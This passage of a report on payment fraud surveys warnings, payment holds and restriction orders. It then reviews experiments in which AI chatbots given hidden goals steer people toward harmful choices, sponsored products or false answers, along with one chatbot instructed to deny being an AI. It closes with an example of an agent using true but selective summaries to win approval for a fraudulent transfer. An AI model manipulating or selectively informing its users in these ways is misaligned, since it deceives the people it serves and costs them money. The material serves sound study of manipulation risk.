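Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking the Human*, tested something closer to a confirmation step. Participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1, 5 or 20 per cent were attacks. An individual attack was significantly more likely to succeed when attacks made up 1 per cent of the messages. That is still 100 times the overall rate of payment fraud in Ireland, which is about one in 10,000. Accuracy may stop falling before attacks become that rare, and an experiment could not easily measure it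 at that rate, but the trend gives reason to doubt that a person would catch a single fraudulent transfer among thousands of legitimate ones.

Some of these misses are slips that people can correct. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let volunteers change their previous answer, and most of the effect disappeared. The volunteers had been pressing "no" by reflex and realising their mistake a moment later. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) repeated the test with more complicated images, like those in baggage screening, and found that people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. A short period to cancel a payment would therefore help the householder if she had tapped too quickly, but not if she had never noticed the new account number.

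Practice may help with the second problem. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues gave searchers short bursts of practice with common targets and feedback on their answers. Afterwards the searchers missed fewer rare targets but raised more false alarms. The payment experiment involved much the same trade-off, since people who are readier to suspect fraud stop more frauds but also more legitimate payments.

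### Browser warnings that people obey

Some warnings remain useful despite habituation. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw in ordinary use, without being told they were part of a study. Users continued past Firefox's malware and phishing warnings only about a tenth of the time, and past Chrome's about a quarter of the time or less.

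Certificate warnings, which appear when a browser cannot verify a website's identity, did worse. Firefox users continued past 33 per cent of them and Chrome users past 70 per cent. These warnings often had an innocent cause, such as an expired certificate on a genuine site, so people had good reason to expect a false alarm. Firefox could also remember that a user had accepted a site, whereas Chrome repeated the warning on each visit, so Chrome users saw more warnings about sites they had already decided to trust.

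*Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), by Felt and colleagues, describes how Google's developers later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. The new page had a bright, obvious button for returning to safety and put the option to continue behind a plain link. The share of users who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points, although the new wording failed to make people understand the threat. As with the buttons in the banking app, the layout affected people's behavior more than the explanation did.

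The malware and phishing warnings have two advantages that a routine payment warning lacks. The browser shows them only for pages on a list of known threats, so a user who sees one is probably in danger. They also fill the page, so the user has to deliberately choose to get past them. A bank that warned customers only about accounts it had strong reason to suspect could have both advantages.

### The missing fraudster

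Nobody was on the phone to the participants in these experiments. Those who faced the fake tax demand had an email, a mock app and a few minutes to decide. They had not spent months talking to the sender, and nobody told them what the next screen would say or why they should ignore it. Ruth, who lost £9,000 to a man posing as her bank, was coached in this way through every screen.

This matters especially for targeted warnings, because the experiment filled in the payment details for participants and gave them no reason to answer the risk questions falsely. A coached customer often lies, as Mr A did four times when he told his bank that he was paying a builder. If the app accepts the false purpose, it may rate the payment as low-risk and omit the warning. A bank can reduce this problem by using information the customer does not supply, such as the receiving account's history.

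Buttons also depend on the customer having some doubt, and most of the scam victims in Commonwealth Bank's survey did not report any. Someone who believes thieves are emptying their account might even see "save for later" as the dangerous choice.

Urgency could be a better thing to test. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026), a study of people whom fraudsters had approached with fake jobs, found that time pressure was the cue most strongly linked to paying. This correlation comes from people's own reports, so it does not prove that removing the pressure would prevent payment. The researchers recommend randomised trials of cooling-off periods and of warnings suited to the situation. A more realistic experiment could also give participants an accomplice who wins their trust and coaches them past the screens, though doing this ethically with people's own money would be difficult.

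## Delays, holds and second people in real payment systems

Fraudsters depend on rushing their victims and keeping them away from anyone who might object. Some payment systems now make the customer wait, and others bring in another person before the money leaves.

| Measure | What triggers it | Who can let the payment through |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time alert | A payment looks out of character or raises scam concerns | The customer, at once |
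| In-call pause | The customer opens a banking app while sharing their screen on a call with an unsaved number | The customer, after 30 seconds |
| UK payment delay | The bank has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the payer | The bank, within four business days |
| Singapore restriction order | Police judge that a person is likely to send money to a scammer | The police, while the order lasts |
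| Banking Protocol | Branch staff notice warning signs | The customer and the bank, after police have stepped in |
| Trusted contact | A transfer exceeds a limit that the customer set | A friend or relative |
| Call-back | A supplier's bank details are new or have changed | The payer, once the supplier has confirmed them |

### Alerts and pauses that the customer can override

National Australia Bank (NAB) shows scam alerts in its app and internet banking while customers are making payments. The alerts cover invoice, investment, romance and purchase scams, and encourage customers to stop and check. NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025) reports that over two months customers abandoned A$48.5 million of payments after an alert, about A$22.5 million in November 2024 and A$26 million in December.

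The bank did not say how much of that money would have gone to fraudsters, how many customers saw an alert or how many paid anyway. The total includes legitimate payments that customers abandoned as well as frauds they avoided. In the mock-app experiment, the best screen stopped about three legitimate payments for every fraudulent one when roughly a tenth of payments were fraudulent. If NAB's alerts did the same, and the payments were of similar size, about A$12 million of the A$48.5 million would have been fraud.

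NAB also says that its customers' scam losses fell while reports of scams rose. But it had recently blocked some payments to high-risk cryptocurrency exchanges, joined a network of banks that share intelligence and added 100 people to its fraud teams, so the alerts may explain only part of the fall.

An alert that relies on the customer's answers is easier to get past. When Mr C's bank asked whether someone on the phone was telling him to pay, he probably said no. A phone can detect the call without asking. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* describes a warning with a single button that ends the call and stops screen sharing. The customer has to wait 30 seconds before continuing, which Google hopes will interrupt the panic the caller has created. After a UK pilot, Google extended the feature to most major British banks. Android Authority's *Android's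 in-call scam protection goes live in the US* (2025) reports that it launched in the US that December.

Google says that the pilot helped "thousands of users" end calls that could have cost them a lot of money. It doesn't say how many people saw the warning and continued anyway. The warning appears only if the phone detects screen sharing as well as the call, so a fraudster who only talks, as Ruth's seems to have done, would not trigger it. A fraudster could also tell the victim to save the number as a contact first, or keep reassuring them during the 30-second delay.

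Other tools check the caller's identity. To counter bank impersonation, the British app-based bank Monzo built a call status feature that shows customers in the app whether the bank is really calling them (Google, 2024). Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls* describes a more automatic version, in which the phone checks with the bank's app when a call seems to come from the bank, and hangs up if the bank cannot confirm it. Major retail banks in Singapore now send an app notification whenever they call a customer, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026).

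Mr C and Aliyah both trusted a caller because his number matched one they found online. A message from the bank's own app would have contradicted him early in the call. It would not help against a caller who claims to be a police officer, or against a fake investment.

### The UK's power to hold a payment

A UK bank normally has until the end of the next business day to get a payment to the payee's bank. Since 30 October 2024 it has been able to take up to 72 hours more if it suspects fraud, as CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)* explains. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) sets out how a hold should work:

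1. The bank notices something odd about a payment. An unusual payment justifies a question but not a hold. For that, the bank needs facts that point to dishonesty by someone other than the payer.
2. If it has those facts by the end of the next business day and needs longer to investigate, it can hold the payment. It must tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the payer can do to help.
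3. The bank talks to the payer or to others who may know more, such as the police. The FCA also encourages it to compare notes with the receiving bank.
4. The bank pays or refuses as soon as it has finished, and no later than the fourth business day.

The payer can't lift the hold but may persuade the bank to lift it by giving a convincing answer. If the payment was genuine, the bank must cover any interest and charges that the delay directly caused, such as a late fee on a credit card. It doesn't have to compensate the customer for a missed investment. The law allows holds but doesn't require them, as the FCA pointed out when it consulted on the guidance.

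The earlier decision rule gives a rough idea of when a hold is worthwhile. Suppose that wrongly holding the builder's invoice costs £40 and the fraud costs £4,000. If a hold saves half of the victims, it breaks even when about 2 per cent of held payments are fraudulent. Holding a company's payroll is harder to justify. If delaying £50,000 of wages cost the company and its staff £5,000, about 17 per cent of the held payments would have to be fraudulent to break even.

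Nobody can yet compare those thresholds with what banks are doing. When Frontier Economics evaluated the UK's reimbursement policy, firms gave it no comparable data on how often they held payments, how many alarms were false or how many genuine payments they delayed. One firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Another said its holds rose at first, but that it then resolved them faster and stopped fewer genuine payments.

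The most encouraging result came from a firm that introduced holds for riskier payments along with new fraud models, clearer name-check messages and better warnings. According to Frontier Economics, the firm's losses were about half what it had forecast, even though it was handling far more payments. But the forecast may have been too high, and the firm made so many changes at once that the effect of the holds can't be separated from the rest.

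### What happens during the wait

A hold gives the bank time to investigate, but it also gives the fraudster time to coach the victim. When the Co-operative Bank held Mr A's payments, the fraudster listened in on the bank's calls with him. But a hold could have saved Ruth £9,000 if it had lasted until the branch visit that exposed the fraud.

Short delays probably work best against impersonation scams, because victims often discover the deception once they hang up and contact the real bank. Romance and investment fraudsters have usually spent weeks or months preparing the victim, and can wait a few more days for the payment.

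In these cases, how the bank uses the delay matters more than the delay itself. Banks and others who answered the FCA's consultation wanted to use it to talk customers out of paying (a practice sometimes called "breaking the spell"), because a customer who still trusted the fraudster could pay through another bank. The FCA confirmed that the law allows banks to use the delay this way. Frontier found that around 12 firms had increased their direct contact with customers, and some had created or expanded specialist teams to handle the riskiest cases as they happened.

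Hong Kong's monetary authority similarly suggests that a bank consider pausing the payment or involving the police if a customer insists on paying after an alert, according to the OECD's *Protecting Consumers from Financial Scams and Frauds*.

### Singapore's cooling-off periods and restriction orders

Singapore's banks use digital tokens to approve transactions. After someone activates a token on a new device, the banks impose a 12-hour cooling-off period during which it can't be used for high-risk changes such as raising a transfer limit. Since October 2025, the major banks have also rejected, or held for 24 hours, digital payments that would take more than half the money out of an account containing at least S$50,000.

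The 12-hour rule is mainly useful against a thief with stolen login details, because it gives the account's owner time to notice. It does little for victims who make the transfer themselves, as they did in 80.8 per cent of the scams reported to the Singapore Police Force in the first half of 2026. The 24-hour rule can catch those transfers too, though a fraudster could avoid it by asking for less than half of the money each day.

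Some victims go on paying after everyone has warned them. A minister defending a new law cited a 64-year-old woman who gave S$400,000 to a supposed lover, according to The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams*. The law, which has been in force since July 2025, lets the police order banks to restrict such a person's accounts. It works as follows:

1. The police judge that someone is likely to transfer money to a scammer, withdraw it to hand over, or borrow it for the scammer's benefit. The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025) says that they consider whether the person has already paid and is still in contact with the scammer. They may also take account of what the person and their family say, Marketing-Interactive adds.
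2. As a last resort, the police issue a restriction order. Banks then stop the person's transfers, cash machine withdrawals and credit, including transactions at a branch counter.
3. The person applies to the police for money to live on or pay bills.
4. The order lasts up to 30 days. The police can extend it five times, for a maximum of about six months.

The police have rarely used this power. *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) reports 12 orders up to 15 February 2026. Ten of the 12 people requested withdrawals for daily expenses, and the police approved all ten. Singapore was recording nearly 17,000 scams every six months, so the police were issuing fewer than one order for every 1,000 scams.

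Nine of the orders were still in force that February. Of the three that had ended, the police lifted one because they thought the person was no longer at risk. The other two expired at the legal limit, so those people regained control of their money whether or not they were still at risk. An order protects savings while it lasts, but someone still has to persuade the victim that the lover or the fund is not real.

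### Branch staff and the police

A second person who hears only the fraudster's story will tend to make the same mistake as the first. Susan thinks a cashier questioned her payment, but the cashier would have had only Susan's word that the request came from her daughter. A call to the daughter's old number might have exposed the fraud.

Under the Banking Protocol, a UK scheme, staff at banks, building societies, credit unions and the Post Office learn to spot the signs of fraud and can call the police to the branch. UK Finance reports that the scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls in 2025, which resulted in 136 arrests and prevented £58.8 million of losses.

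In one case that April, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for gutter work came back to the branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them in a van and were waiting outside. A member of staff called the police, who stopped the van and arrested the two men in it on suspicion of fraud. The customers said the company had cold-called them and given them no contract. The police could deal with the roofers directly, without relying on what the roofers had told their customers.

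Most fraudsters are not near the branch, and the scheme produced about one arrest for every 88 calls in 2025, compared with one in 49 since it began. It also reaches few of the people who need it, because customers make most APP fraud payments in a mobile app. Even when a customer visits a branch, staff may see nothing wrong, as when Ms L brought in the paperwork for a genuine loan.

Police can also pass on what they know before the customer tries to pay. In 2025, UK forces sent payment firms 741 notices about customers who were particularly vulnerable to fraud. In a Singapore trial, police gave banks a list of accounts linked to scams. For every account on the list, the banks found and disrupted at least one more that nobody had reported. Such a list is useful even if the customer lies, because it concerns the person receiving the money.

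### Trusted contacts

Some banking apps let customers involve someone they know. Monzo, for instance, lets customers choose a friend or relative to check transfers above a limit the customer sets. The customer makes that choice before a fraudster has had a chance to tell them that the matter is secret.

Friends and relatives often know things that a bank doesn't. A relative may know, for example, that the daughter's phone is working or that nobody in the family has planned any building work. Relatives helped to expose the frauds against Katie and Mr C.

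But if the contact sees only a name and an amount, and then asks the customer what the payment is for, the customer may give the same coached answer they would give a bank. Speaking to the customer in person and checking one fact with somebody else would be safer. Fraudsters can also exploit the arrangement by posing as the contact or persuading the victim to appoint an accomplice. A dishonest relative could use it to control someone's spending.

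Embarrassment is another obstacle. Francesca hid her online romance from her family, so she might never have chosen a contact, or might have kept each payment below the limit. People who sign up are likely to be more cautious than average, so a bank could not judge the feature simply by comparing their losses with everyone else's.

### Ringing the number already on file

Businesses have a simple way to test a request like the one from the householder's builder. The accounts clerk can ring the supplier:

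1. The clerk treats an email with new bank details as unproven, however familiar the sender.
2. The clerk finds the supplier's telephone number in a contract or record that is older than the email.
3. The clerk asks the supplier to read out the account number. Reading it to them and asking "is that right?" invites a distracted yes.
4. A colleague checks the note of the call before releasing the payment.

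The supplier knows its own bank account and has no part in the fraud, so it is a much better second person than another manager reading the same email. The check can still fail if the fraudster wrote a month earlier to "update" the supplier's telephone number. It also doesn't protect against a dishonest supplier, who will confirm the details.

Singapore's figures suggest that many businesses skip the confirmation call. Losses to business email compromise, in which criminals pose as suppliers or senior staff, rose from S$19.5 million in the first half of 2025 to S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026. The 262 cases in the later period had an average loss of almost S$219,000. Police said victims typically discovered the fraud when the real supplier chased a late payment, or when they finally checked with the supplier.

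No bank or police force appears to count the frauds that call-backs prevent, but call-backs would pay for themselves even if they rarely stopped one. If staff time costs £20 an hour, a ten-minute call costs about £3.30. The average UK invoice fraud cost £17,900 in 2025, so the calls would break even if one in every 5,400 stopped a fraud of that size.

### How much the prevented sums mean

The £58.8 million that the Banking Protocol is credited with saving averages about £4,900 per emergency call. That total presumably reflects what customers were about to withdraw or send. The true saving could be larger, because the roofers might have come back for a third payment, or smaller, if some customers went home unconvinced and paid from their phones.

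The Singapore Police Force estimates that it and its partners prevented at least S$127.1 million of losses in the first half of 2026 by intervening with people who were being scammed. Actual losses were S$410.6 million, so if the estimate is right, these interventions saved nearly a quarter of the money that would otherwise have been lost. Total losses also fell by 17.9 per cent from a year earlier, but Singapore had introduced several other measures that may have contributed, including orders to Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation scams.

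None of these figures was measured against a control group. *Authorised Payment Fraud*, a guide for governments by Jones, Kraft and Subramaniam (2026), describes 15 common interventions but does not rate how well each one works, partly because success depends heavily on local conditions. Leaving out ratings is sensible, but it gives a government little idea of which intervention to try first.

Banks could learn more about whether alerts work without leaving obvious victims unprotected. Suppose a bank sends an alert whenever a payment's risk score reaches 80. Payments scoring 79 and 81 should be very similar, so the bank could compare how many in each group later turned out to be fraudulent. It could also check whether customers who abandoned a payment paid the same person the next day, and whether anyone else reported the receiving account. Those two facts would make NAB's A$48.5 million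 figure much more informative.

### Cost and delay

Honest customers bear much of the burden of holds. Frontier heard particular concern about businesses, because a hold can disrupt wages, supplies or a property purchase. A consumer group described a client who could barely leave home and relied on online banking, so a frozen account was a serious problem.

Payments that start outside the bank's own app cause further problems. A shopper may believe they have paid while the shop believes the payment has failed, and the money may then arrive days later. One payment company told Frontier that completed purchases fell by about 10 percentage points after a bank began asking customers to use a card reader the first time they paid a merchant. Banks reply that they see fewer warning signs when another company starts the payment, and the same may be true when an AI agent starts it.

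Financial technology firms feared that banks would use the delay power to obstruct payments to newer rivals. In Vixio's *UK's 72-Hour Payment Delay Rules Disappoint Industry*, the payments adviser John Burns replies that an account at such a firm is not in itself a reason for suspicion, and that banks regularly treating it as one could expect questions from the regulator.

Banks also say they direct most of the extra checks at riskier payments, and some customers are grateful once they understand why. The Financial Ombudsman Service told Frontier that it received relatively few complaints about delays. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone whose £60 purchase fails will probably pay by card instead of complaining.

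Some of the fraud also moves elsewhere. Frontier estimates that UK losses from scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, although cryptocurrency scams were growing anyway. In Singapore, fraudsters get victims to hand over cash, gold and luxury watches. Stopping a bank transfer still helps, because collecting a gold bar is slower and riskier for the criminal than receiving a payment.

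### Loss of autonomy

Singapore's law raises the hardest objection, which is that it overrides adults' decisions about their own money. The Star's *Tough love to protect scam victims* (2024) described it as aimed at "stubborn scam victims" who insist that nobody is deceiving them. Adults are normally free to give money to unsuitable partners or make bad investments. The police may also be wrong about whether someone is being scammed, and a person under an order has to ask them for money to buy groceries.

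The main reply is that the victim has not really chosen the outcome. The 64-year-old woman wanted to help a man who loved her, and no such man existed. Stopping her payment prevents a false approval. This argument is strong when the police have good evidence of fraud, but weaker for someone like Miss S, who knew she was paying scammers.

Singapore has limited the intrusion by making orders temporary, allowing money for living costs and using the power rarely. It could go further by letting regular bills go through automatically or capping transfers instead of blocking them. When a member of parliament asked about both ideas in March 2026, the Ministry of Home Affairs replied that banks would have to make significant changes to their systems, so the government would not prioritise this for now. That may be a reasonable decision for 12 people, but it would be much harder to defend if the police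 were issuing thousands of orders.

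## Experiments on persuasion and summaries by AI

When a householder questions her AI agent about a payment, the agent answering her is also the one asking for her approval. To measure how much an AI system can change people's choices from that position, researchers usually give it a secret goal and compare the people who talk to it with others who had honest advice, one-sided reading material, a human persuader or no help.

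### Advisers with a hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to rate four responses to an invented dilemma, discuss the dilemma with a chatbot and rate the responses again. One response was in the person's interest and the other three were harmful. Some participants talked to a neutral chatbot that tried to help them, and others talked to one with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful choice.

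In financial dilemmas, such as what to buy, people moved to a harmful option in 61 per cent of cases with the manipulative chatbot and 28 per cent with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62 and 36 per cent.) In emotional dilemmas, such as how to handle a conflict, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

The experiment had no group that decided without a chatbot, so these gaps combine the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice. Good advice helped considerably, with people switching to the best financial option in 32 per cent of cases with the neutral chatbot and 5 per cent with the manipulative one. The choices were also hypothetical, which may have made participants more willing to follow the chatbot's advice.

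In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) gave 2,012 regular e-book readers a real choice of a book from a large catalogue. They secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time.

| How people found a book | Chose a sponsored one |
|---|---|
| Search engine, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
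| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% |

Listing the sponsored books first made little difference, but the chatbot's persuasion more than doubled their share. The researchers found no significant differences between the five models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Fewer than a quarter of the people who talked to an openly persuasive but unlabelled chatbot reported noticing any bias.

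The stakes were low, however. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and more than 60 per cent in every group did. The persuasive chatbots changed which book people chose but did not significantly change how many kept one. Approving a payment is more like deciding whether to keep a book than which one to choose, since the approver is deciding whether to go ahead at all, and she has much more than a dollar to lose.

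### An adviser with instructions not to deceive

A compromised agent might try to win approval without lying. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind came close to testing this in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They randomly assigned 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India to three groups. One group read cards that favoured one side of a question. The other two discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. For one of these groups, the researchers told the model not to invent information or deceive anyone. For the other, they told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency.

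The table compares the cards with the version of Gemini instructed not to deceive. The percentages come from the paper's counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who began on the opposite side from the cards or the model.

| Topic | Changed sides: cards | Changed sides: Gemini | Committed money: cards | Committed money: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 52% | 60% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 12% | 15% |
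| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 10% | 10% |

Gemini was most effective on investments, the topic closest to a payment, but it changed people's stated preferences much more than their willingness to commit money. In the investment task, it raised the share of participants who changed sides by 27 percentage points. Participants could also stake a bonus of about a pound on the mix of funds they had just chosen, and Gemini raised the share who did so by 8 points. The rise in policy donations was too small to rule out chance.

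On health, the model did no better than the cards. Participants found it repetitive on that topic, perhaps because its safety training kept it close to its script. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, possibly because the researchers presented them as reviews by other users.

These comparisons measure only how much a conversation adds to the effect of the cards. The cards were one-sided too, so the comparisons probably understate the total effect of one-sided advice.

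Telling Gemini to use manipulative tactics made it clearly more persuasive only on health, where the share of people who changed sides rose from 41 to 55 per cent. On investments, 65 per cent changed sides, compared with 62 per cent when the model was told not to deceive. In the policy conversations, the instruction raised the share of the model's messages containing manipulative tactics from 9 to 30 per cent, but had no clear effect on how many people changed their minds or acted. Sabour and colleagues likewise found that giving their chatbot a list of psychological tactics as well as a hidden goal did not lead to more harmful choices than giving it the hidden goal alone.

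Teaching approvers to recognise pressure may not protect them, because a calm request can be just as misleading as an urgent one. In the Google DeepMind study, people were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt. Those appeals may have put people off, or the model may have used them more on people who were already resisting.

### AI against people paid to persuade

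*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion on questions with checkable answers. Of the 1,242 participants, 888 took a ten-question quiz and earned money for accuracy. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and rewarded the human persuaders for success.

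| Who took part | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the truth | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz taker with Claude | 82% | 55% |
| Quiz taker with a human persuader | 78% | 62% |

People working alone got 70 per cent of the quiz questions right. Those with a deceptive Claude as a partner got about 15 fewer right in every 100, roughly twice the drop caused by a deceptive person. Most people still rejected the wrong answer, but they knew that their partner's input might be unhelpful. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive than people overall, but it was more persuasive than they had been when promoting wrong answers.

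Claude's advantage over the human persuaders began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about a point with each quiz question. People who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one were less likely to follow Claude afterwards. Their compliance fell from 73 to 60 per cent, whereas a similar experience with a human persuader made no difference.

An approver would have fewer chances than the quiz takers to learn this way. About half of Claude's arguments in the quiz were for wrong answers, and many quiz takers knew enough to catch one. If one in 1,000 of an agent's requests is harmful, its user may see hundreds of good requests before a bad one, and may not find out it was bad until the money is gone.

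In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, against professional fundraisers. Each of the 2,888 participants had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p and Claude by 21p. The fundraisers came from a firm that had collected more than £800,000 for the charity, but they had to use typed messages in this experiment and might have done better face to face.

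Giving a few pence to a real charity is a much easier decision than paying £4,000 to a new account. Still, the experiment shows that an AI system can persuade people to give money, not only to report a different opinion.

### A week of messages

Most of these conversations lasted minutes, far less time than a romance fraudster spends gaining a victim's trust. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, simulated this trust-building stage over seven days. They told volunteers they would be messaging two people on WhatsApp. One was a person with six hours of training in fraudsters' methods, and the other was a chatbot running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o in support. The chatbot sent short messages with typing delays and occasional errors, and was instructed to deny being an AI.

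The chats stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app. Of the 22 people who finished the study, ten (46 per cent) installed the chatbot's app and four (18 per cent) installed the human partner's. Volunteers also reported more trust in the chatbot, which one called "a very good listener", and sent it most of their messages.

With so few people, the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The human partner also recommended a puzzle game and the chatbot a productivity tool, so some volunteers may simply have preferred the productivity tool. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew before the end. The study is better evidence that a chatbot can keep up a friendly deception for a week than that it is two and a half times as persuasive as a person.

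Criminals already use these tools. The researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of whom had been trafficked. From late 2024 onwards, they asked 34 of them about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT every day, for example to translate messages or draft replies. Senior staff still handled the stage at which victims paid, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. The evidence from real scams is therefore about AI that helps to build trust, while people still seem to do the final coaching that gets victims past a bank's warnings.

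### Why agreement is not approval

In the same series of experiments as the donation test, Hackenburg and colleagues had people rate their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text and rate it again. AI systems moved the ratings by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them.

The advantage came largely from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

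Claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

A one-line approval card has no room for 37 claims, so it should remove much of this advantage. A chat window beside the card would restore it, because the approver could ask the agent why and receive several paragraphs. Brevity limits the agent's influence but doesn't remove it, since even the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as a trained debater.

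However, agreeing with an argument is different from approving an action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both in 14,779 people in the UK. Participants talked to models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about a real petition and could then sign it with their name and email address. In two experiments, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral chat.

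Across 15 combinations of model and conversation style, the effect on people's opinions had almost no relation to the effect on how many signed (correlation 0.05). Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Studies that measure only opinions are therefore a poor guide to how many people would approve a transfer.

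The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the petition. This makes the result relevant to the householder, who already wants to pay her builder. A requester only has to keep her from stopping, without having to change her mind. Still, signing a petition takes almost no effort, and the researchers caution that more demanding actions may be different.

### What summaries change

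In the persuasion experiments, people knew they were in a conversation and could argue back. But a summary can influence an approver before she realises there is anything to argue about. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) points out that a language model may alter, omit or add information when it summarises a document. This can change how the document's subject is framed, even if nobody intends it.

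*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports the closest experiment to a test of true but selective summaries. Researchers added AI summaries that stressed either benefits or harms to search results pages about four debated issues. Readers' attitudes, intentions and policy support shifted towards the summary's position, compared with those of people who saw no summary. Every sentence in such a summary can be accurate, because most debated subjects have both real benefits and real harms. But a change in intentions may not lead to a change in behaviour.

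In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied how buying intentions depend on whether people read an AI summary before or after customer reviews. They showed 278 people an Amazon AI summary and four customer reviews for each of four products, and asked how likely they were to buy each product for a friend. A summary moved buying intentions towards its verdict by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale when people read it before the reviews, but by only 0.4 when they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants said they found the reviews more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more.

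Negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. The researchers' estimates imply that a negative summary lowered buying intentions by about 1.4 points when people read it first, while a positive one raised them by 0.3. But about half of the time, people's answers did not change after they read a summary.

The researchers created opposite versions of each summary by reversing its judgements, so that "easy to use" became "difficult to use". The experiment therefore tested the effect of a summary's verdict and position, and it provides little evidence about the effect of leaving out a true fact.

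The evidence on tone is mixed. In the quiz, Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words of complete certainty, such as "totally", than human persuaders did, and that people complied more with persuaders who used them. In the political experiments, AI systems used fewer of these words than people did and still persuaded better. An approver therefore can't rely on an unusually certain tone to spot a misleading summary.

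### Two accurate summaries of one invoice

The householder's agent could describe her builder's £4,000 invoice in either of these ways:

| Answer it invites | Summary |
|---|---|
| Yes | Your builder has invoiced you for £4,000. Payment details arrived from his usual email address on Tuesday, and a transfer to the account ending 7741 is ready. |
| No | This £4,000 would go to an account that isn't on your builder's invoice. The invoice gave one ending 2208, and an email replaced it with one ending 7741 two days later. |

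Every sentence in both summaries is true. The reassuring summary includes the new account number but leaves out the old one, so the householder has nothing to compare it with. Under the earlier decision rule, that omission alone is enough to make her approve.

Order and tone add to the effect. The reassuring summary begins with a bill she was expecting and mentions the account last. "Usual" and "ready" make the payment sound routine, but the "usual" address doesn't prove that the builder wrote the email, because the fraudster used the builder's real mailbox. The other summary begins with the discrepancy, so she reads the rest with that in mind. If the shopping results apply here, the warning would also affect her more than the reassurance would.

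The warning is selective too, because it leaves out that the amount matches the invoice and that honest builders sometimes change banks. It could therefore lead her to refuse a genuine bill.

Reading the source could correct a bad summary, as the reviews did in the shopping experiment. But those reviews came from several customers, none of whom was trying to deceive the shoppers. Here, whether reading the source helps depends on which document she opens. The invoice shows the account ending 2208, while the fraudster's email contains only the story about roof timbers.

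None of these experiments tested a pair of summaries like this on people about to make a payment. Researchers could do so fairly easily in a mock banking app by keeping the underlying documents the same and varying only which facts the summary includes.

### Labels, fading effects and honest advice

Telling people who is influencing them seems to help less than one would hope. In the bookshop experiment, the share choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent when participants saw a warning and prominent "Sponsored" labels, but the difference could have been due to chance. When Salvi and colleagues later told participants which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book instead of taking the dollar fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with persuasive chatbots, and most people who had wanted their book still did.

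Earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling a message as AI-generated did not reduce its influence either. The householder already knows that her agent is an AI, and she couldn't tell from such a label whether the agent was compromised.

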